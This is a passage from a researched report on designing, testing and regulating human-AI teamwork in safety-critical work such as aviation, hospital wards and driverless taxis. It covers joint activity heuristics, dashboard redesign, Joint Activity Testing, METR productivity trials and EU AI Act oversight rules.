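Radpour accepts that people can become complacent and that errors can be correlated, but these are different problems. Errors can be correlated because some hazards are hard for everyone to see. Suppose an AI misses 30 of 100 hazards, and a person working without it would miss 15 of those 30 and five of the other 70. If she works exactly as before and heeds the AI's warnings, the pair misses 15 hazards instead of 20. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second checker, but they can't make the pair worse than the person alone. The pair can be worse only if the AI changes what she does. The nurse experiment showed that AI advice can do this, although it didn't measure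 m.

The threshold also depends on how good the AI is compared with the person. It equals the person's miss rate when working alone divided by the AI's miss rate. The first two rows of this table use Radpour's figures, and the third uses invented ones.

| Situation | Person alone misses | AI misses | Both miss, if independent | Pair does worse once the person misses this share of the AI's misses |
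|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert person | 20% | 30% | 6% | 67% |
| Tired person on a night shift | 50% | 30% | 15% | Never |
| Alert person, unusual hazards | 20% | 90% | 18% | 22% |

As long as the tired person heeds the AI's warnings, relying on it can't make her miss more hazards than she would alone. Even if she stopped looking altogether, the pair would miss 30% of hazards instead of 50%. An unconscious pilot is the extreme case, because he will miss every hazard.

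Unusual hazards are more worrying. If the AI misses 90% of them, almost any loss of vigilance makes the person and the AI together perform worse than the person alone. Because such hazards are rare, this drop in performance could go unnoticed in a laboratory's average results.

False alarms also matter because they take time that staff could spend on real hazards. Suppose staff carry out 10,000 checks that include 100 real hazards, and the AI wrongly flags 5% of the rest. At ten minutes each, the 495 false alarms would take more than 80 hours. Radpour treats false alarms as a nuisance and missed hazards as the real danger, which is often right for a single alarm, but the lost time adds up over many.

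Measurements of people and AI working together are better evidence than these calculations. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That result already includes the effects of any complacency or distraction the AI caused in those cases, and it doesn't require assuming that human and AI errors are independent.

### What the successes share

In the successful cases, the machine provided something people lacked at that moment. The student pilot needed the aircraft to pull up within seconds, and the doctors on the CONCERN wards needed to know which patients were worrying the nurses. The machine also left most of the work, and therefore most of the practice, to people. Auto GCAS flies the aircraft for only a few seconds at a time, and CONCERN depends on nurses continuing to examine their patients.

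The right timing depends on who has to act. Auto GCAS can wait until almost the last moment because it flies the recovery itself. A hospital warning has to come hours ahead, because a person must read it, see the patient and perhaps find a bed.

An alert also helps only if someone is free to respond. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI alert that calls a hospital's rapid response team automatically. Like Auto GCAS, it acts without waiting for permission, so nurses don't have to make the awkward phone call that Sarro made. Fewer patients died after the hospital introduced it, but the team was also called out more often. The benefit outweighs the extra calls while the team has time to spare. When the team is busy, an automatic call for one patient could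 delay help for another, whereas nurses who know how busy the team is might decide which patient can wait.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The flight-control experiments involved 15, three and ten people, mostly students, so they can't show how airline crews would perform in a real emergency. Auto GCAS has saved twelve pilots, which is enough to show that it can work, but they all flew fighter aircraft, and an airliner can't make the same abrupt manoeuvres. The hospital studies are much larger, though the CONCERN trial covered only two health systems in the north-eastern United States. None of these systems is an AI agent that plans and carries out a long task. A clear trigger and a brief intervention would be much harder to define for such an agent.

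Each of them also deals with a danger its designers anticipated: a damaged control surface, a collision with the ground, or a deteriorating patient. Most of the benefit is therefore robustness. Auto GCAS and CONCERN go slightly beyond that because they can respond to a familiar danger even when its cause is new. For example, a nurse may check more often on a patient with a disease she has never seen before, and CONCERN's score will rise even though the model has no information about the disease.

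## How should AI be designed so that people can work with it when things go wrong?

Auto GCAS can safely take over an aircraft because its designers knew which danger to look for. The designers of a hospital agent or a fleet of driverless taxis can't list everything that might go wrong, but they can make it easier for people to notice that the machine is failing, correct it, and keep using the parts that work.

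### Why dividing up the work isn't enough

Fitts's rule works well if the best performer of each task, person or machine, stays the same. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) uses an imagined ambulance service to show why the best performer may change. Software picks the fastest route to a patient. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour to the driver. When the driver reaches the blockage, he sees that he can get round it across a golf course, and the software works out a new route from there. Route planning would normally be left to the software, but here three people contribute to it, and nobody could have predicted which of them would know something useful.

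Many engineers have replaced Fitts's rule with a scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. At several intermediate levels, the machine proposes an action and a person approves or vetoes it. The 2023 paper argues that this gives people too small a role. It cites a study of military transport planning in which the machine's options were usually out of date because circumstances or the commander's priorities had changed. When planners could adjust the settings behind the options and add their own, they considered a wider range of plans than they might have alone.

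The word "autonomous" also causes confusion, because it can describe what a machine is able to do or what people allow it to do. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues call these self-sufficiency and self-directedness in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013). Giving a machine more freedom than it can handle is dangerous, while giving it less is wasteful. NASA, for example, micromanaged the early Mars rovers with a large team of engineers because a failure would have been so expensive. Even when ability and freedom match, people may struggle to work with a machine they don't understand. Bradshaw and colleagues compare such a machine to a coworker who does his own tasks well but can't coordinate with anyone else.

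Resilience engineers want designers to start from joint activity, meaning work where two or more people or machines depend on one another to complete a task. Designers still decide who does what, but they also have to work out what each person or machine will need from the others when the plan changes.

### Machines as team players

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts with four requirements for coordination between people. People have to agree to work together, be predictable to one another, be able to influence what the others do, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

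A Basic Compact is an agreement, usually unspoken, to put shared goals ahead of some of one's own short-term goals and to warn the others before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on his hazard lights to show that he is no longer driving as other people expect.

Common ground takes continual effort. During an Army exercise that researchers observed, a critical event appeared on the staff's shared display. The display didn't show who had seen the event, so the brigade commander called one of his staff to check whether they had noticed it.

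The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. An automated team member would have to keep to the compact, model its teammates' intentions, behave predictably, accept direction, and make its status and intentions obvious. It would also have to interpret other people's signals, negotiate goals, plan jointly, help direct attention to what matters, and limit the effort of coordination.

Some of these aims conflict. A dashboard that rearranges itself to suit a nurse's habits is more adaptable but less predictable, because she can't be sure where anything will be. Klein et al. warn that operators may become reluctant to adapt to a machine that keeps adapting to them.

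It is also hard to decide when the machine should alert its operators. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. They may learn of the problem only when the autopilot is close to its limit, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Designers usually add an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such alarms typically come too early or too late. The alert that Eraslan and colleagues tested, which responded to unusual changes in the reserve, is one attempt to improve the timing.

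In 2004 no machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact. The researchers thought future machines might manage it as a young child or a novice does, taking language too literally and missing nuance. Language models have already exceeded part of that forecast, because they can follow loosely worded instructions and discuss a change of goal. The compact's commitment to warn others of trouble is harder to meet, because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't detected. The hospital agent, for example, keeps ordering potassium without detecting that the blood sample was mixed up.

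### A robot and a hose

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned these ideas into a method for engineers. They distinguish help that a team needs from help that only makes it better. A blind person needs a guide dog to find the way, whereas being told that it has started to rain is useful but not necessary. They think optional help often separates great teams from good ones. The guide dog also shows how one solution creates another requirement, since its owner needs a way to direct it.

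The method has three parts. Engineers first identify what the participants need from one another, then choose and build ways to provide it, and finally check how each addition affects the rest of the system. The first part works like this:

1. Break the job into small tasks, and list the knowledge, senses and skills that each one requires.
2. For each task, rate how well each person or machine could do it alone, and how much the others could help.
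3. Look for tasks that someone can't do, tasks that someone does unreliably, and tasks that more than one of them could do.
4. Choose which kinds of help to support, then work out what each participant has to be able to see, predict and change.

The paper illustrates the fourth step with an earlier robot that steered around obstacles but sometimes couldn't tell whether it could drive over one. In those cases it sent its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question, and decided on its own if no answer came in time. For this to work, the operator had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask at predictable moments, and the answer had to change the robot's route.

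Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot, with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

The team first tried to automate the grasping and lifting by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This often failed because the robot couldn't check its grip and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. The team then let the operator preview each movement and run the recording one step at a time, but any failure still meant making a new recording. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

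The team used 50 of these recordings during five attempts at the hose task. Half ran without intervention. Eight did not achieve the intended result, and the team recovered each time.

The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. But three of the five attempts would have failed without the older controls, which moved one joint at a time. An engineer looking at the 99% figure might have removed those controls.

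Johnson's team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The win is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the team had also worked hard on a reliable walking algorithm, which may have mattered more. The method's inventors also built the robot's software, so the competition doesn't show how well other engineers would do with the method.

### Fourteen heuristics

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers rules of thumb for checking a design, which are quicker to use. The rules come from a review of 120 articles and are grouped under five things that people and machines have to do together.

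| Function | What the design should provide |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Signals that people can notice and tell apart; data arranged so that changes form a visible pattern |
| Making sense of them | Displays that match how complex and uncertain the situation is; current data alongside past values and expectations |
| Adapting | The least assertive technology that will do the job; deference to people; adjustable human involvement |
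| Shifting perspective | The overview and the details together; easy movement between different views |
| Coordinating | An explanation of how the machine generally works; an explanation of its current output; clear modes; predictable behaviour; signs that the machine's picture doesn't match the world |

Assertiveness is how strongly a machine intervenes in someone's work. At the lowest level, the machine does nothing. At higher levels, it can display data neutrally, highlight some of the data, recommend an action, or interrupt until the user responds. At the highest level, it can stop the work or take control. Jalaeian and co-authors advise designers to be conservative, because a misleading intervention does more damage when it is forceful. They count any AI inference as at least moderately assertive, even if it only filters out information that seems irrelevant.

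The nurse experiment broadly supports this scale, since predictions influenced the participants more than highlighting did. But bad highlighting still misled people, even though highlighting is near the bottom of the scale. A more assertive system is also sometimes better. Auto GCAS, for example, takes control of the aircraft, which can save an unconscious pilot who couldn't respond to a hint.

To defer to people, a machine must let them take full control and must not sway their judgement so much that they never think of doing so. An override button meets only the first requirement. If a prominent low risk score has already convinced a nurse that a patient is safe, she has no reason to press it.

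Adjustable involvement means that people can take on more or less of the work as conditions change, which requires enough time as well as the right controls. Jalaeian and colleagues say the workload shouldn't force people to rely on the automation, and that they should be able to do the task without making full use of it. In a hospital, meeting this standard depends as much on staffing as on interface design. The imagined clinic that cut four of its ten radiologists would fail to meet it even with excellent software.

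Taken strictly, the rule would also forbid some useful machines. Nobody could balance a walking robot by remote control with a half-second delay, and 70 people can't drive 3,000 taxis. In such cases, it is more realistic to require that people can slow the operation down or stop it safely.

The last and most ambitious of the fourteen is that a display should let people see when the machine's model of the world is wrong, even if the machine can't detect the error. The display should show how the machine has interpreted the situation, which data it is using, and what other data exist, so that people can compare its interpretation with the actual situation. For example, if mud covers a driverless car's sensors, the software may register obstacles on a clear road. A passenger who can see the car's map of the obstacles can spot the error by looking out of the window.

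On Flight 302, such a display might have shown the two sensors' angles, 74.5 and about 15 degrees, next to a message that MCAS was pushing the nose down because of the higher reading. The crew would still have had very little time, but they could have spent less of it working out what was moving the stabiliser.

This approach works only if people have information that the machine lacks or doesn't use. If the laboratory mixes up two blood samples and the nurse's screen shows only the chart, the nurse will see no sign of the error there, because the chart, the agent's reasoning and its order will all agree. Some software can detect part of the problem. The sepsis tool COMPOSER, for example, withholds a prediction when a patient's data look too unfamiliar. But this kind of check would probably miss a low potassium result from the wrong patient, because the result would look ordinary.

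### Redesigning the night-shift display

These rules would change the screen used by the nurse with six patients. Suppose her dashboard shows each patient's name beside a large coloured bar with the percentage risk of deterioration, and puts vital signs on another page. An alarm sounds when the risk passes 60%, and the hospital sends its emergency team only to patients above that level.

| Change to the display | Failure it addresses | Heuristic |
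|---|---|---|
| Graphs of vital signs fill most of each row, with the score as a small number at the end | The bar dominates the nurse's judgement | Least assertiveness |
| Each graph has a shaded band for that patient's usual range | A reading that is normal for most people is abnormal for him | Data in context |
| The score fades as its data get older, and the time of the last reading appears beside it | The score rests on late observations | Showing a mismatch |
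| A short line lists what the model has no data on, such as how alert the patient is | Staff treat a low score as a complete assessment | Showing a mismatch |
| A "worried" button calls the same team as a high score | The nurse can't get help for a patient with a low score | Deference |
| If a nurse marks a reading as wrong, the model ignores it until someone repeats the test | The system keeps acting on a reading she has rejected | Deference |
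| She can hand routine watching of chosen patients to the software and take it back, and the graphs still work if the model fails | She has to rely on the model equally on quiet and busy nights | Adjustable involvement |

The shaded band would also help with needless alarms. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a marathon runner whose resting heart rate is so low that a standard hospital alarm goes off constantly. Showing the runner's usual rate makes it obvious that the alarm's threshold is wrong for this patient.

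At half past two, the man in bed four has a risk score of 12%. The old display shows him as a short green bar. The new one shows the nurse that his last blood pressure reading was taken at ten to midnight. The upper figure was 118, which looks fine, but his shaded band runs from 140 to 160. She has just noticed that he is slow to answer, and his row shows that the model has no data on alertness. She measures his blood pressure again, gets 96, and presses the button. The model hasn't detected anything, but the display has helped her see why its score might be wrong.

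The changes have drawbacks. If the graphs take 20 seconds longer to read for each patient, checking all six every hour takes two more minutes. That is manageable on a quiet ward but harder on one that is already behind. The button will bring the emergency team to some patients who turn out to be fine. A small, faded score is also easier to miss when it is right, so the hospital would probably want to keep the alarm for very high scores. The heuristics call for both signals that people will notice and technology that doesn't impose itself, but they include no formula for balancing the two.

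CONCERN, which had good results in a large randomised trial, follows only some of this advice. Its icon doesn't interrupt anyone, which fits the rule on assertiveness. But the heuristics recommend graphs and continuous data for complex, uncertain situations, and icons and categories only for simple ones, whereas CONCERN reduces a patient's condition to green, yellow or red. Graphs might have saved more lives than the icon, but busy doctors might also never have looked at them.

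### Keeping track of several agents

A person who supervises many AI agents can't study a detailed display for each one. Suppose an engineer has 20 agents that each take 60 steps an hour, and she needs 20 seconds to check a step. She can check 180 of the 1,200 steps each hour, or 15%. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes such oversight as allocating scarce attention, so designers need rules for when an agent should stop and ask.

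Supervising AI involves more than watching it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies to coding agents an older account of supervision, in which the supervisor plans the work, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. Good preparation can reduce the need to intervene. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers limited what their agents could do before handing over a task, for example by forbidding certain code libraries. They also drafted plans with the agents, because agents left entirely alone often filled gaps in their instructions badly.

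Supervisors also need to know what the machines are about to do so that they can intervene in time. Woods proposes "What's Next" diagrams, which would show the coming actions of several automated systems alongside other events. On Flight 302, such a diagram might have shown the captain that MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds after he released his trim switches, unless the crew turned off the electric trim. He would then have known that trimming for two seconds could achieve very little.

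So far, Woods reports only custom-made examples and no tools that work at scale. Such a diagram should be feasible for MCAS, which followed a fixed rule, but an AI agent may depart from any plan it displays. Designers could require the agent to announce important actions several minutes ahead, and block any that it hadn't announced. This would make the agent slower but easier to follow. Klein and his co-authors describe a suitable mechanism, which they call policies. These are limits that people can change while the system is running, and they apply whether or not the agent cooperates.

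*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes matching the amount of supervision to the work, with four modes for critical infrastructure such as power grids, transport and hospitals.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Set safety limits in advance, then leave the system to run | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| On the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Steady operation and predicting maintenance |
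| In the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Restoring a service after a failure; most uses in hospitals |
| In command | Set the goals, limits and rules for the whole system | Crises and disaster recovery |

An organisation can use several modes at once and switch between them. This partly answers an objection to the older levels of automation. Bradshaw and his co-authors report that a US Defense Science Board task force wanted the military to stop arguing over such levels, because a mission involves many simultaneous functions, and each may need a different arrangement.

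The San Francisco blackout shows the appeal of the scheme and a gap in it. Waymo's remote staff were in the loop when they confirmed that cars could cross at dark traffic lights, and the cars' requests for confirmation backed up. Waymo's later remedy was to tell the whole fleet about an outage. This puts people in command, because one decision covers every car, and it is the mode Sharma and Pursiainen recommend for a crisis. However, somebody has to recognise the crisis early enough to switch modes, and Sharma and Pursiainen don't say what should trigger the switch. They also acknowledge that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis, which is when their scheme relies on it most. Their proposal is conceptual, and they haven't tested it.

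### When should a machine defer to a person?

Jalaeian and his co-authors argue that people must be able to take full control of a system because they are always responsible for what it does, even while the automation is in control. They cite the 737 MAX as a warning.

But a person isn't always the better judge. Some decisions have to be made too fast for anyone, as in a power grid or a walking robot, and others are too difficult. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* reports that Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake, at least not in time. If they had been able to veto its moves, they might have blocked some of the best ones. In the study of ear diseases, clinicians were usually wrong when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own diagnosis.

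When an AI chooses between two options and all errors are equally harmful, overriding it is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases that staff reverse. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 such decisions and gets 50 wrong. Staff reverse 60 of the decisions, including 20 that were wrong. They correct 20 errors but create 40 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 70. Overriding would still be worthwhile if each corrected error would have done three times as much harm as each new one.

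A hospital could collect these figures and restrict overrides where they usually do harm. But the figures would come mostly from ordinary days. If the laboratory mixes up its samples one night, staff who distrust the AI may be right nearly every time, and a rule based on last year's record would stop them from overriding it. The case for keeping an override therefore depends mainly on how likely such failures are, how much harm they would do, and whether staff would recognise them.

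Designers can resolve part of the dispute by treating permission, override and limits as separate choices. Auto GCAS doesn't ask permission to pull up, but a conscious pilot can override it. An automatic grid controller acts alone within limits that engineers have set. Requiring approval for every action would make both useless, while letting people stop them or change their limits would reduce their usefulness much less. The hardest cases are those where an override could itself be disastrous and the person may not understand the situation. Deferring to the person is a poor rule in those cases unless the person has information that the machine lacks.

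### Does the advice work?

Jalaeian and his co-authors refined their heuristics with the people who would use them. Eight practitioners tried an early version on five designs. Another 13 then each used a revised version to score two technologies from 1 to 5 on how well they followed each heuristic, and commented on the wording. This probably made the heuristics easier to apply, but it doesn't show that displays designed with them help anyone handle a failure. The researchers call for that to be tested.

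The recommendation that the machine explain its decisions is the most doubtful, because experiments have found that adding explanations to a machine's advice brings little benefit on average. Woods recommends the heuristics in slides that also list the finding that explanations did not improve joint performance.

The heuristics require more than the annotations that Morey and Rayo tested in the nurse experiment. An explanation that followed them would show a nurse which data the model lacks and when it tends to fail, and would let her change an input to see how the score changes. This might help her decide when to ignore the model, instead of only giving her reasons to believe it. But it would also take longer to use, and she may not have time at half past two in the morning.

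The wider theory has a similar gap. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* says that turning the patterns found in studies of joint cognitive systems into working designs "remains largely undemonstrated". It recommends a different framework, cognitive work analysis, which starts from the purposes and limits of the work instead of from how people currently do it. This suits AI, because few people have worked with it long enough for researchers to learn from observing them. But the paper's example, an ambulance service, is also imaginary, so the paper can't show that dispatchers would get help to patients any sooner.

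## How should people and AI be tested together, and who answers for the result?

To find out whether a display helps a nurse or a dispatcher, testers have to watch people use it, including when the AI behind it is wrong. Developers seldom do this. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) points out that testers have focused more on the machine's performance than on how operators use it. According to *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, but hardly anyone tests whether people manage to do so. Testers also often ignore cases where a person overrules a machine that was right.

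A well-designed technology still needs testing. Rayo told Ohio State University that even a technology that does well on his lab's design heuristics "probably still isn't quite ready". He and his colleagues have been developing Joint Activity Testing, the method used in the nurse experiment, since 2020.

### Joint Activity Testing, step by step

The method measures how well people and an AI do a job together as the job gets harder. A hospital could test the night-shift dashboard like this:

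1. Decide what counts as doing well, such as recognising an emergency within ten minutes.
2. Choose past cases of rising difficulty. In the hardest ones, the signs conflict or two patients deteriorate at once.
3. Run the AI on the cases and sort them by how well it does. If it never does badly, look for more cases.
4. Ask nurses to work through the cases, some with the AI and some without, and don't show anyone the same case twice.
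5. Report the results separately for cases where the AI did well, moderately and badly, and show how they change with difficulty.

Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) says that organisations doing safety-critical work should, at a minimum, evaluate people and AI together and cover the full range of the AI's performance, from strong to weak.

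The unaided results separate a hard case from a harmful tool, and the last step can reveal a difference that an average hides. These invented figures give the share of emergencies that nurses recognise with two competing dashboards:

| Difficulty | Dashboard A | Dashboard B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 98% |
| Moderate | 80% | 92% |
| Hard | 70% | 50% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

With A, performance falls steadily, so the hospital might expect about 60% on even harder cases. With B, it collapses, a pattern Woods calls brittleness. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method partly for this kind of extrapolation, to anticipate how people and machines will respond to untested scenarios.

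Extrapolation can mislead because every test has to stop somewhere. If the testers had stopped at moderate cases, they would have chosen B. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which promotes the method to industry, advertises predictions of brittleness in "rare but critical scenarios". A fair check would be to hide the hardest cases, predict their results from the easier ones, and then run them.

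The method is also slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, as its developers acknowledge in AI Frontiers. If 30 nurses each review 12 cases at ten minutes a case, the reviews take 60 hours. Testing three levels of AI performance, each with and without help, makes six combinations with only 60 reviews each. That is enough to detect a drop from 80% to 40%, but not one from 80% to 75%. Someone also has to find the cases, build the simulation and analyse the results. Running the algorithm alone on thousands of old records would take far less time.

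A test can miss a danger by covering the wrong cases or by being too small. One remote worker helping one Waymo at a dark junction would probably have done well. The company would have needed to send a room of workers a sudden surge of requests to discover the San Francisco problem.

The researchers' third rule is therefore that organisations shouldn't rely on patching each fault a test uncovers. A patch can introduce new faults, and it doesn't fix the ones the test missed. They want evaluations to focus on helping staff recognise and recover from failures. This is sensible, although a hospital that finds a fault should still fix it.

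### Why users' own impressions are not enough

METR's trial of software developers is the best-known reason to distrust nurses' own reports of whether the dashboard helps them, though these would be much cheaper to collect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A virtual coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

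Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had saved them 20%, but the times they had recorded themselves showed that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown finding is out of date because the developers used AI tools from the first half of 2025. METR began a second trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, though both results were compatible with no effect.

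METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people who expected the most from AI avoided the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation.

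Newer models seem to have raised productivity further. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all worked on making the same software run faster. People using a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using an older one achieved in eight. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it doesn't measure the total benefit of using AI.

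People's estimates of that benefit are still hard to trust. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

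Speed at programming is a poor guide to safety in a hospital, so these numbers don't apply there. However, the first trial shows that skilled people can think a tool is helping them when it is slowing them down. A nurse could similarly think a tool is making her more accurate when it is making her less so.

Another practical lesson from the second trial is that a hospital should make the comparison with unaided work before the tool becomes routine, because later it may struggle to find staff willing to work without it.

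### Looking for trouble on paper

A hospital can start looking for problems before it has anything to test. One way is to use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which Hollnagel introduced in 2004. It assumes that everyday work always varies a little, and that several harmless variations can combine into a serious one. The analyst describes a job as a set of functions, which are things that people or machines do, and lists six aspects of each. The table shows these aspects for the function "calculate the risk score".

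| Aspect | Meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the function works on, or what starts it | The patient's latest readings |
| Output | What it produces | A score for each patient |
| Precondition | What has to be true first | The patient has an open record |
| Resource | What it needs while it runs | Computing power and a network |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The model's settings |
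| Time | When it has to happen | Every hour |

The analyst then asks how each output might vary, for example by being late or imprecise, and traces how that variation affects other functions. On this ward, the function "take observations" supplies the readings for the score. When the nurse is busy, she uses the score to decide whom to observe first, so the two functions form a loop.

She normally starts her round at two o'clock and spends ten minutes with each of her six patients, so she reaches bed four at half past two. Tonight a patient in another bay falls, and she starts at twenty to three. To make up for the delay, she sees the patients with high scores first. The man in bed four has a low score based on readings from before midnight, so she leaves him until last and reaches him at half past three. That is an hour later than usual, 40 minutes because of the fall and 20 because of the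 ranking. Late rounds and old scores are both common, but together they delay the one reading that could correct his score.

This analysis suggests moving patients up the list when their readings are old, a remedy that an accuracy test would not reveal. But it can't measure how often the delay happens or how many patients it harms. The result also depends on how well the analyst knows the work. Someone who has read only the procedure would leave out the loop, because the nurse uses the score in a way that no procedure describes. The method is probably most useful for finding cases that a Joint Activity Test should include.

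Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, look more narrowly at the points where a person and a machine exchange information. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw what the person and the machine each do, side by side.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Go through a general list of failures at each point. The machine's output might be inaccurate, for example, or it might change too easily.
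4. Rewrite the relevant failures in terms of the actual job.
5. Trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The approach was tried on an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The idea for this AI came from an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency.

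In their example, the recommended order might keep changing, or the controller might need too long to understand it. Tracing backwards, they find that small changes in the data could make the order keep changing. Tracing forwards, they find that a controller who repeatedly can't follow the recommendations may start to ignore them all or accept them without understanding them.

Designers can prevent some of these failures. If a light is green above 50% and red below 50%, it will flicker between the two when the value hovers around 50%. Designers could instead make it turn green only above 55% and red only below 45%.

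This kind of analysis can reveal habits that take months to form, which a one-hour simulation would miss. But it finds only failures that the analyst's questions bring to mind, and applying the analysis to an imaginary system can't show whether it would find more failures than ordinary safety analysis.

### Safety as continual redesign

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, argues that engineers should stop treating a design as finished. Safety engineers traditionally define the conditions in which a system will operate, list the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and check the design against that limit. Dietterich (2025) argues in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that machine learning can fit this process if developers collect training data for every scenario. Too often they gather whatever data they can find, so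 their statistical guarantees hold only while conditions resemble those in the data.

The traditional process deals with known hazards. Dietterich, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that safety is also a control problem. Budgets shrink, staff leave and surroundings change, so the organisations that build, run and regulate a system have to keep correcting it. Designers make this harder when they minimise cost or weight, because their designs then tend to be close to the limit of what is safe. Such a system withstands the hazards its designers considered but may fail under others.

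Dietterich therefore wants developers to keep the whole design process "on standby", so that they can revisit an earlier decision and choose differently when conditions change. Waymo did some redesign of this kind, but only after the blackout, when it found a way to alert its entire fleet to a power cut. Dietterich would look for earlier warnings by counting anomalies and near misses.

Some near misses are easy to overlook. Dietterich gives the example of a driverless car that has to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, so the car measures a distance of more than two metres and records no problem. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss because it depends on what would have happened if she had stayed where she was.

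Hospitals have the same difficulty. If a nurse ignores a patient's low risk score and calls a doctor, who treats him in time, the patient may never deteriorate. His record will then make the low score look correct. Retraining the model on such records could lead it to give similar patients low scores.

Dietterich's slides don't discuss how much retesting continual redesign would require. Each change to the software makes the last joint test less relevant. If the supplier updates the model every month, repeating the 60-hour test each time would take 720 hours of nurses' time a year. The hospital would need a smaller set of cases for minor updates and a rule for when a change is big enough to need the full test.

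He also concedes that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new, and that AI still needs ways to recognise counterfactual near misses. General-purpose AI is harder to manage than a driverless car because it usually has no defined operating conditions and its technology changes very often.

### What to record after deployment

Monitoring should let the hospital reconstruct what the AI showed, what the nurse did and whether she still had other options. For the dashboard, useful records would include:

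- each score, with the software version and the age of the readings behind it
- what the nurse did next, and what happened to the patient
- for a sample of patients, how worried she was before she saw the score
- near misses, including those that staff prevented, and how long the hospital took to deal with the cause
- how well staff do when the AI is off, and how much spare time they have

*NAIL-G*, a framework for nurses' use of AI, suggests counting near-miss reports each quarter and measuring the share of AI recommendations that staff check independently. A rise in reports, however, may mean either that the tool has become more dangerous or that staff have become more willing to report. The checks could also easily become a formality, like the pain scores that nurses entered in the Dutch hospital.

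Acceptance rates are more informative alongside outcomes. If an AI makes 10,000 recommendations and staff reject 50, the low rejection rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that staff rarely check its recommendations. If a later review finds that 100 of the recommendations were wrong, staff must have accepted at least 50 wrong ones, even if every rejection was justified.

Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for operators whose pattern of accepting the AI's advice is unusual. This could identify someone who needs training or who has noticed a fault that others missed. But if managers use the pattern to discipline nurses for overrides, they will recreate Woods's double bind, and nurses will stop overriding the AI.

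### What the rules require

NIST, the US standards institute, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework recommends that organisations define who oversees an AI system, document how that oversight works, and measure the system in conditions similar to actual use. An organisation could do this through a joint test of people and AI, but it could also follow the framework without one.

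Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should be able to remain aware of. It doesn't explicitly require an experiment that compares how people perform with and without the AI, although technical standards under the Act could require one.

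Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The date for a particular hospital therefore depends on the type of system and on what happens to that proposal. Aircraft are mostly outside Article 14 because the EU regulates them under separate aviation law.

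Morey, Rayo and Woods criticise both documents for calling for human oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions. The criticism is largely fair, though Article 14 recognises automation bias.

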